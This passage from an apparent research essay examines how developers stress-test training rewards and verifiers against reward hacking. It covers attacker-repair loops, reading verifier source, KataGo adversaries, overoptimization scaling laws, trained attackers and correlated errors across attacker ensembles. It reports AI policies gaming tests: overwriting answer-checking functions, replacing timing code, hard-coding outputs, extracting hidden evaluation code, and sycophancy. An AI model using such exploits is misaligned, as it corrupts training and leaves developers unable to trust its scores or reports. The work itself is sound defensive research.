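|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
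| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Honest solve rates barely changed, so these gains don't come from verifiers that reject everything. But moving the verifier to its own workspace, which requires no attacker, had already cut Opus 5's success without the source from 69.9% to 30.1%. The 15 rounds of attack and repair produced the remaining gains.

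Most of the loop's contribution depended on Luna having access to the source. When Luna attacked without it, Opus 5's success rate hardly changed after the second round and ended at 25.8%, only slightly below the 30.1% with separation alone.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the loop with a one-off repair, in which Luna collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier and the repairing model then fixed them all at once. With the usual checks on patches, Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of attempts without the source and 83.3% with it. Skipping the checks lowered these rates to 18.6% and 72.5%, but honest success fell to 83.0%.

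One task, a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why repeated rounds helped. Luna first overwrote the function that compared the program's results with the right answers, so that it checked nothing. The repairing model wrote its own comparison function, and Luna overwrote that too. After that second attack, the repairing model built the comparison into the tests themselves. The one-off repair had left the original function in place. Opus 5, with the source visible, exploited that version in all three attempts but failed in all three against the version from the loop. Overall, the loop cost about six times as much as the one-off repair, though both had the same limit of 45 attacks per task.

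The method worked less well on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks that is probably closer to real training material. Opus 5 succeeded in 90.1% of attempts with the source and 35.1% without it. Even without the source, it exploited half the tasks at least once in three tries.

All these results come from tasks that the weaker model can solve, because a patch is kept only if Luna can still solve the task honestly. But a developer training a frontier policy needs tasks that weaker models usually fail. To check patches on those tasks, the developer would have to rely on stored solutions, which missed the bad patch in the example above, or use the policy itself as the solver.

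### When the policy knows what the attacker knew

After hardening, Opus 5 exploited 18 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks without the verifier's source and 73 with it. The difference was larger on KernelBench, where attacks without the source almost never worked, but each of the three models could still exploit at least three-quarters of the 53 tasks when it could read the verifier. So the repairs mostly protect against attackers who know less than Luna did. This substitute for a stronger attacker depends on the attacker knowing more than the policy, an advantage that disappears if the policy reads the verifier or works out what the verifier checks.

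Policies do try to read verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation, and one of OpenAI's training runs reinforced attempts to find evaluation code. A separate workspace stops the policy from reading the verifier's code directly, as long as the isolation holds. It doesn't help if the policy has already learned the code. KernelBench's timing code is public, so a later model may have learned it in training.

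A policy may also be able to infer the checks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes experiments in which a model sees only a programming task and a proposed solution. The model must predict whether a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete test suite, would accept the solution, and explain how a wrong solution could pass. Models tuned with human feedback showed a stronger form of this ability, even when they cheated less openly.

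Such guesses can be wrong. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, tried to defeat a check that didn't exist. But training corrects them, because each score provides a little information about the verifier and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. After tens of thousands of scored attempts, a policy might behave as if it had read the parts of the verifier's source code that matter for its exploits.

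Giving an attacker outdated information can be worse than giving it none. Zeng and colleagues gave some attackers a list of eight known ways to cheat on Terminal Bench. Before hardening, the list raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 95.4%. After hardening, attackers with the list succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, compared with 12.1% for those without it. Attackers with the list may have wasted effort on methods that no longer worked.

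A developer who expects the gap to close could keep hardening until informed attackers also fail, but nobody has shown that this is achievable. With the source visible, Opus 5's success fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds, but the next 13 rounds lowered it only to 63.1%.

The developer could also give the source to a copy of the policy instead of a weaker model. With enough attempts, the copy should find whatever the policy would find without the source, since it can always ignore what it has read. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker and a policy from the same generation probably think of much the same exploits. The remaining danger then comes from what the policy learns during training, and the source may help the copy anticipate some of that too.

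### How a weak Go program beat KataGo

The game of Go provides a well-studied case of a weaker system beating a much stronger one. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human when it searches ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million.

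The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary had much the same advantages as someone testing a reward. It trained only on games against KataGo and didn't need to play well against anyone else. It could also query KataGo's neural network about any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

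In a stress test, KataGo corresponds to the verifier, particularly one that is itself a capable model. The result therefore shows that a less capable attacker can find a serious flaw in a judge model, but not that it can find every flaw a strong policy would. The policy in training also resembles the adversary, since both practise against a fixed opponent and only the score counts.

Later attempts to repair KataGo show that finding one successful attack is far from finding them all. An earlier adversary had won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then used the same method to train an adversary against the repaired program, and it learned the ring attack.

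KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. This stopped the existing adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One resembled a hacker-fixer loop. In each of nine rounds, an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that KataGo, won 81% of its games against it at a moderate level of search. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which human players easily learn to counter.

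The fixed rule about passing blocked its exploit completely, while training on examples of the ring protected KataGo mainly against the versions it had seen. Patches to test suites are more like the rule, which may be why the two hardening loops made lasting progress. If a developer retrains a judge model on examples of exploits, the result may be closer to KataGo's partial protection against the ring. Both hardening papers used verifiers made of ordinary code, so their success rates are weak evidence about judges. Unlike the Go adversaries, their attackers also did not train against the verifier.

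### Corrupting answers instead of searching for exploits

Some tests use a method called grader mutation, which replaces the attacker with a list of known mistakes. Rajan did this with the script that corrupted scientific outputs. The tester already knows the corrupted outputs are wrong, so nobody has to judge whether a high score reveals a flaw.

Five of the 40 verifiers failed this test, and no attacker had exploited any of them. One was the verifier that checked only row counts and minimum values. The other four accepted outputs that the script had scaled or corrupted too far, including a susceptibility map with every value multiplied by 1.34. Rajan fixed four of the five, but a specialist needs to decide how much error is acceptable in the map.

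Attackers probably missed these flaws because they were looking for shortcuts. The script started from a correct answer, which the attackers didn't have, and tested which errors the verifier would accept. A policy might run into the same flaws without trying to cheat. If an honest method gives values that are a third too high and the verifier accepts them, training will reinforce that method.

Testers can apply the same idea to a judge model by perturbing answers whose quality they already know. The score should stay the same when they change something irrelevant, such as length or layout, and fall when they make the answer wrong but keep its style. In the *Gaia2* experiments, the judge passed wrong answers that contained strings of complex code. A test of this kind could have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to add code to the answers.

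The main weakness of these tests is that they cover only the errors on the list, usually one at a time, while a policy can combine errors or make new ones. Because the tests change only the submitted answer, they miss exploits that interfere with the scoring, such as replacing the clock on KernelBench. They also can't detect when a policy reached a correct answer by cheating. In the DNA task, the attacker submitted the right message, so a verifier that rejected every corrupted message would still have given the attacker full reward.

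## Giving the same model more search and training compute

A developer who has no stronger model can still give the attacker more compute. The attacker can start as a copy of the policy, taken just before training. The developer then either has the copy attempt each task many times and keeps the attempt with the highest proxy reward, or trains the copy to find exploits. If a model with search is a stronger optimizer than the same model without it, premise 3 is much weaker, because the developer can build a stronger attacker from the frontier policy itself.

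The claim is true for a single attempt, since the best of 1,000 attempts nearly always outscores one picked at random. But training is also a search that the attacker has to match, because the policy makes tens of thousands of attempts and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score well.

### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to add search is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers from the model, score them all with the proxy reward and keep the highest. The kept answers amount to a new policy. Researchers usually describe how far it has moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

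KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, π(y) is its probability under the new policy, and E_π is the average over answers from the new policy. The unit is the nat. If every answer the new policy gives is e (about 2.7) times as likely as it was before, the divergence is 1 nat.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n keeps that answer only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. The answer therefore becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this factor is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, which is −1/n among the kept answers. So

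KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Samples (n) | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 12.8 |
| about 10²² | 50 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. The formula assumes no ties, so it overstates the change for a pass-or-fail verifier, where drawing more samples has almost no effect once nearly every batch contains a pass.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than sampling can, because each update starts from the policy that the last update produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when training did not penalize it. No feasible amount of sampling from the starting policy can match a training run that moves the policy by 50 nats.

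Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, because much of the change that training makes may have nothing to do with the reward. KL divergence also adds up over the length of an answer. In an answer of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes), an average change of 0.005 nats per token comes to 50 nats. A training run with that much divergence therefore can't be assumed to optimize the reward as strongly as a search over 10²² samples.

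A large change in behaviour can also produce a small KL divergence. Suppose the policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and training makes it use the exploit every time while changing nothing else. The divergence is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. A low KL therefore doesn't show that a run is safe, and matching the run's KL doesn't show that a test is adequate.

### Previewing over-optimization by sampling

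The idea that sampling could show in advance what training will do to a reward comes largely from experiments by Gao and colleagues. They studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. Optimizing against a reward model often improves answers at first and then makes them worse. Finding the turning point requires knowing the true reward of many answers, and human judges are too expensive for that.

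Gao and colleagues therefore let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as the proxies. For each proxy they measured how the true reward changed under best-of-n sampling and under reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in true reward over the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

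best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β take different values for the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

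The true gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain falls to zero by 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples. At 10,000 samples the gain is still about 1.22, and measurement noise could easily hide so small a drop. The tester would also have to measure the true reward to notice it, because the proxy score is still rising.

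The formula did pass a test within its own method. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they checked it with up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats.

Predicting the results of reinforcement learning from best-of-n sampling is harder. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods gave quite different results at the same KL, but much more similar results at the same proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true reward at first and later reached a higher peak in true reward. A tester could use a sampling experiment to estimate the true reward under reinforcement learning, but only up to the highest proxy score that sampling reaches, and the developer most needs a warning about scores above that.

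*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a curve of the same shape for models trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Answer quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, so these data hardly favour one over the other.

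Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. When both were optimized against the same proxy, their true rewards peaked at almost the same KL, and the gaps between proxy and true reward were almost the same size. This is some evidence that a more capable policy doesn't always exploit a reward more. But they tested only two sizes, and they thought none of their models was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expected that their curves might not hold for models that can.

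### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more preferences held up better, but they found no simple law for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons between answers, and the policy may move by at most K nats, then the average gain in true reward is at most

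σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits. A policy that moves only K nats can't concentrate enough on good answers to gain more than σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. Even if the policy always picks the best relevant answer among those 2M, the expected gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

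With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the most favourable case, the second limit becomes the binding one at 13.3 nats. The ceiling on the true reward then stays at about 5.2σ however much further the policy moves. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.8σ, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

In the earlier work, an experimenter had to measure the turning point for each proxy. Here, the developer can estimate from the amount of data how much optimization is worth doing, without any attacker. If the proxy score keeps rising as optimization goes far past that amount, the developer has good reason to suspect that the policy is exploiting errors.

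Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter model to define the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached as they increased M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The evidence that growth is slow is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

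The study used two methods that don't train a policy. The first was best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The second approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers among the same 8,192. Neither can move the policy by more than about 9 nats, so the law is untested in the range that long training runs may reach.

It also does little against the exploits that worry developers most. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, and it limits how much a policy can gain but not how much it can lose. It covers rewards learned from comparisons, but no number of comparisons would reveal the flaw in a test suite that accepts a table of five answers.

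### An exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts

With a test suite, the tester usually wants to know whether a particular exploit will appear at all. Take again an exploit that the starting policy finds once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a test of 3,000 attempts misses it is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻⁰·³ ≈ 74%.

Even without reinforcement, there is only about a 0.3% chance that it never appears in a training run of about 59,000 attempts, the length of the runs by Deng and colleagues.

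An exploit can strongly affect training even if it appears only a few times. A common training method, which Deng and colleagues used, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the policy makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and only an exploit passes, that attempt gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9. If half the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of 1. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve legitimately.

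The tester therefore has to compare the size of the test with the size of the whole training run. If 3,000 test attempts turn up no exploits, the tester can be 95% confident only that no exploit occurs more often than about once in 1,000 attempts. The test can easily miss an exploit that occurs between once in 1,000 and roughly once in 59,000 attempts, and that exploit can then appear during training.

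The problem gets worse when a verifier has many flaws. If there are 20 separate exploits, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any given attempt, 3,000 attempts would find about five of them on average, and the tester might think the search had gone well. The chance of finding all 20 is about two in a trillion. With 59,000 attempts, it rises to about 95%.

Telling the attacker to cheat can save most of this effort. If the instruction raises the chance of an exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about 30 of 3,000 attempts will find it. This is probably why short tests find so many exploits in practice. The instruction helps much less in finding flaws that reward honest mistakes, like those that Rajan's corrupted outputs exposed.

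Predicting the results of a large sample from a small one could also save effort. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) do this for best-of-n in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They fit a bell curve to the highest scores in the small sample and use it to calculate the best score to expect from a larger one. To support the assumption that the highest scores follow a bell curve, they show that the upper ends of samples of 5,000 scores followed one closely.

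That assumption is most likely to fail for rare exploits. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, most samples of 3,000 attempts will not include it, and its score may be far from the curve. On KernelBench, the scores of ordinary programs would have given no hint of the speedup that an attacker could claim by slowing down the reference program.

### Whether search can replace training

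Matching the number of attempts isn't enough if training teaches the policy something the attacker never learns. In the studies of pass@k, repeated sampling matched training on many mathematics problems but failed completely on one family of puzzles.

Search also has limits in Go, where KataGo still lost most of its games to the adversary when it searched about 2,400 times as many steps per move. Training on examples of the ring attack did stop that adversary. The search judged positions with the same neural network, so it kept making the same mistake. Similarly, an attacker that samples from a fixed model gains little from extra attempts if the model rarely starts on an approach that would work.

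A tester can search more efficiently than best-of-n. Li and colleagues' method generates several partial answers, completes each a few times, predicts which has the most potential, and uses the remaining compute to complete that one. With the same compute, it found higher rewards than best-of-n. But because it concentrates on one partial answer, it may find a single exploit efficiently and miss others that a tester who wants coverage needs to find.

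The attacker can also learn from its failures as it goes. The clearest evidence on language models comes from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026). Its attackers try to make other AI models disobey their instructions, so the targets are models, not rewards. In one experiment, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it queried its target repeatedly and saw each result before the next query than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

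Wallace and colleagues then compared this kind of search with training. They gave the same ten tasks and tools to GPT-5.5 and to GPT-Red, an attacker they had trained from GPT-5.5 by reinforcement learning, and counted successes as each used more tokens. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled.

Since the two attackers started as the same model, the difference must come from training. The comparison covers only ten internal tasks, with three runs per attacker, and nobody has published the same test for attacks on rewards. Still, the result fits the pattern of the puzzles. Search can substitute for training on problems the model is already close to solving, but it is a poor substitute when the model isn't close. A test that relies on sampling alone will tend to miss exploits the policy has to learn.

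### Training an attacker against the reward

A developer can deal with this by training the attacker too. That also answers premise 4, which compares the trained policy with its own untrained snapshot. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker from the same starting model as the policy, against a frozen reward model.

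They trained a second network, the auditor, alongside the attacker. The auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, and estimates whether a high-scoring answer is good or exploits an error. The attacker receives a higher reward when the reward model scores its answer highly and the auditor also rates the answer as good. As the auditor learns to recognize one kind of exploit, the attacker has to look for others.

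Beigi and colleagues then used the results in two ways. First, they retrained the reward model on what the attacker found and trained the policy against the repaired version, which is a reward stress test in the ordinary sense. Second, they left the reward model unchanged and multiplied each reward during the policy's training by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the auditor detects a likely exploit.

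They measured three kinds of exploitation: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long answers, and cheating on programming tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Policy | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
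| Trained on the original reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Trained on the repaired reward | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Trained with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The repaired reward is the most informative case here, because the attacker and the policy started from the same model. Repairing the reward removed 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 79% of the increase in length, but only 46% of the increase in cheating on tests. The policy still cheated on nearly a third of the programming tasks. Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other two models they tried.

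Training an attacker on this scale was clearly worthwhile, but its coverage didn't lead to a sound reward. We can't tell from the results whether the attacker missed some exploits or found them and the repair failed. Beigi and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, arguing that retraining is a single fix that the policy can eventually get around. KataGo was only partially protected against the ring after training on examples of it, which also suggests that the repair was at fault.

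The auditor did better, and it didn't make the policy less useful. The policy solved 38.4% of programming problems on held-out tests, compared with 37.1% after training on the original reward. Even so, cheating ended at almost five times its starting rate. Beigi and colleagues kept the auditor frozen at this stage, reasoning that it had already faced an attacker trying to evade it and that ordinary training would put it under less pressure. But once the auditor's verdict affects the reward, the policy also gains by evading it.

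In their experiments, an auditor trained on cheating in programming could barely recognize sycophancy or padding, and vice versa. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, its accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.84 for cheating when the auditor had trained on it. The attacker's misbehavior spread more easily to other tasks. In one experiment, an attacker trained only on programming became sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, though nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training an attacker may therefore produce a model that misbehaves in ways no one intended, so developers should keep it separate from the models they plan to release.

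The experiments used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and learned reward models. The auditor needs access to the reward model's internal activations, and a test suite has none, so the auditor has no direct equivalent there. The attacker can still be used with a test suite, because any verifier that can train a policy can also train an attacker.

### The cost of a trained attacker

GPT-Red shows how much compute a developer might need to train an attacker at the frontier. Wallace and colleagues report that training it used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models, and they believe this is the largest published safety training run. OpenAI calls the amount unprecedented for work purely on safety.

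OpenAI could spread that training compute over many uses. GPT-Red trained in a wide range of environments, and it also worked in settings and against models that weren't in its training. If an attacker on rewards generalized this well, a developer could train it once and use it on each new verifier. Otherwise the developer would have to train an attacker for every group of similar tasks, and a large training run may include many such groups.

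The GPT-Red results suggest caution about training against a single fixed target, which is the natural setup for a frozen verifier. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against an unchanging target, the attackers became good against that target but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on one style of attack. Doing worse against other targets hardly matters to someone testing a single verifier, but settling on one style does, because an attacker that earns full reward from its first exploit gains no reward by finding another.

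OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker and a varied group of targets together, so that old attacks stopped working. In a stress test, repairing the verifier can also keep the attacker from relying on old attacks, as can adding a term to its reward for unfamiliar exploits, as Beigi and colleagues did. Either way, the attacker needs enough compute to keep learning after each change.

### When the policy gets the same compute

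Suppose a developer gives the attacker as much training as the policy will get. The attacker and the policy start from the same model and train against the same reward. If the attacker only maximizes the proxy reward, its training is a trial run of the policy's training. The developer can see what the attacker found, repair the verifier, discard the attacker and begin the real run.

A rehearsal covers many exploits that a short test would miss, including those that depend on skills the policy acquires along the way. But two runs of the same recipe don't find the same things at the same time. Suppose a particular exploit turns up in a fraction q of all such runs. The probability that the rehearsal misses it and the real run finds it is

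q(1 − q),

which is 25% when q is one half. With k independent rehearsals the probability is q(1 − q)ᵏ. To get it below 1% for every possible value of q, the developer would need 37 rehearsals, each as expensive as the real run. If there are 20 such exploits, each found by one run in ten, a single rehearsal leaves the policy an average of 1.8 exploits that the developer hasn't seen.

The calculation assumes that the attacker behaves like the policy. Telling the attacker to cheat, showing it the verifier's source code or rewarding it for new exploits should make it more likely to find any given exploit, so one such rehearsal could replace several ordinary ones. But an attacker that trains mainly on cheating may learn less about solving the tasks. Rajan's comparison of two Claude models suggests that much of a model's ability to exploit tests comes from ordinary coding skill, so a tester would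 probably want the attacker to practise solving tasks honestly as well.

The policy also has an advantage over the attacker because it trains after the developer has repaired the verifier, and the repairs may have introduced flaws that the attacker had no chance to find. To check the repairs properly, the developer has to run the attacker again. Each further round takes about as much compute as the last if the attacker starts from scratch, and somewhat less if it continues from its previous training.

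Equal compute therefore makes the contest roughly even, apart from any advantage the attacker gets from its instructions and information. To give the attacker a clear compute advantage, the developer has to train the policy for less time than the attacker. That is possible for a short run, or for a policy much smaller than the largest the developer could train. It is hardest for a frontier policy, because any compute the attacker uses could instead make the policy more capable, and a competitor may put all its compute into its own policy.

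The advantage also depends on the length of the training run. A developer who tests a reward with 60,000 attempts and then trains on it for 59,000 has tested with at least as many attempts as the training uses. If the developer later extends the run to 600,000 attempts, the policy becomes likely to find exploits that have a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up on each attempt. The original test would have missed each of these more than half the time.

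## Using many different attackers

A developer without a stronger model may still have access to several models of roughly equal strength. An ensemble of attackers is a group of different models that each search the same frozen reward for exploits. The tester pools what they find and repairs the verifier against all of it. With k attackers, coverage requires only that

Reach(policy) ⊆ Reach(attacker 1) ∪ … ∪ Reach(attacker k).

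Attackers that are each weaker than the policy might together find every exploit it would find, if they are good at different things. For example, one model might be good at cheating timing code and another at forging files.

Using many attackers differs from using an ensemble of reward models, where the developer changes the reward itself by training on a combination of several reward models' scores. It also differs from running one attacker several times, because repeated runs find exploits that the attacker missed by bad luck but not exploits it can never find. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a similar difference when small models estimated unknown quantities. Errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent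 to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

Testers can at least use every flaw that any attacker in the ensemble finds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key, nobody can tell which model to believe. In a stress test, the tester checks every attempt that earned the reward, so one successful attacker out of fifteen is enough to expose a flaw.

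### Independent misses and shared blind spots

Suppose each of five attackers misses half of the exploits the policy could find. If their misses are independent, all five miss a given exploit with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that 20% of the exploits lie beyond all five attackers. Each attacker still misses half overall, so it misses 37.5% of the remaining 80%. The share that all five miss is

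0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵ ≈ 21%.

Adding more attackers can't bring this below 20%. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which every attacker finds the same easy 20% of exploits and the misses on the rest are independent.

| Attackers | All misses independent | 20% beyond every attacker | 20% found by every attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% | 8% |
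| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.7% |

The last two columns are identical for one attacker and for two. A tester who compared the attackers only in pairs would find a correlation of 0.25 between their misses in both cases, and couldn't tell whether a larger ensemble would miss almost nothing or a fifth of the exploits. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves more generally that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group of models fails together.

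### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on correlated errors comes from exam questions and judging tasks, not from searches for exploits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

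The value of an ensemble of attackers depends on how often its models fail on the same question. Agreement on a wrong option doesn't measure this, but a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer. Up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the 20 rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject, so the figure overstates the models' shared errors.

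Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. In outline, the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All the questions were multiple choice.

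More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The effective number of independent judges among n judges with average correlation ρ is roughly

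n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is 1.4 for these three.

Adding five small, weaker open models to a group of six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models shared few errors with the frontier models (a correlation of 0.07). This suggests including some weaker attackers in an ensemble. But the result may not apply to attackers, because a judge that guesses between two answers is still right half the time, with errors uncorrelated with any other judge's, while an attacker that guesses almost never finds an exploit.

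The link between capability and correlation varies. On a second dataset, the three frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the open models, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A group of three Gemini models was about as correlated as the open models on that dataset. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied language models as trading agents, found that a pair's average capability predicted how correlated its behaviour was, but sharing a provider did not. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had almost independent errors (a correlation of 0.12), while a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Correlation seems common and often high among frontier models, but a tester can't infer how correlated a particular set of attackers is from their capability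 or their makers.

Chen measured joint failure using 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above the prediction. The joint failure rate was 7.9% on programming tasks graded by running the code. On science questions, it was 12.7% when models had to write their own answers, and lower when they could choose from a list. A search for exploits has no list of options to guess from, so studies based on multiple choice may understate how often attackers miss the same exploit.

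If the policy has the same blind spot as the attackers, the exploits they all miss do no harm unless the policy learns to find them during training.

### What different attackers found on the same tasks

Zhong and colleagues' audit of command-line tasks used three attackers, and *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made more than 40,000 attempts to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. At least one attempt appeared to succeed on 395 tasks, and further attacks and checks confirmed 331 of these as exploitable. The table shows the attempts in the dataset.

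| Attacker | Exploits | Honest solutions | No reward | Attempts that were exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 61% |

Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, compared with less than 2% for Gemini, although the prompt told Opus to look for ways around the verifier. Its lower attack success rate may therefore reflect how it responded to the instruction more than how well it can find exploits. A tester who relied on one model might mistake its honest solutions for evidence that the verifier is sound, which is a practical reason to use several attackers.

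The dataset has about 11 successful attacks per task, but many repeat the same trick. In 62% of successful attacks, the model wrote a program that passed the tests without any real logic. In 12%, it replaced or altered system programs or libraries.

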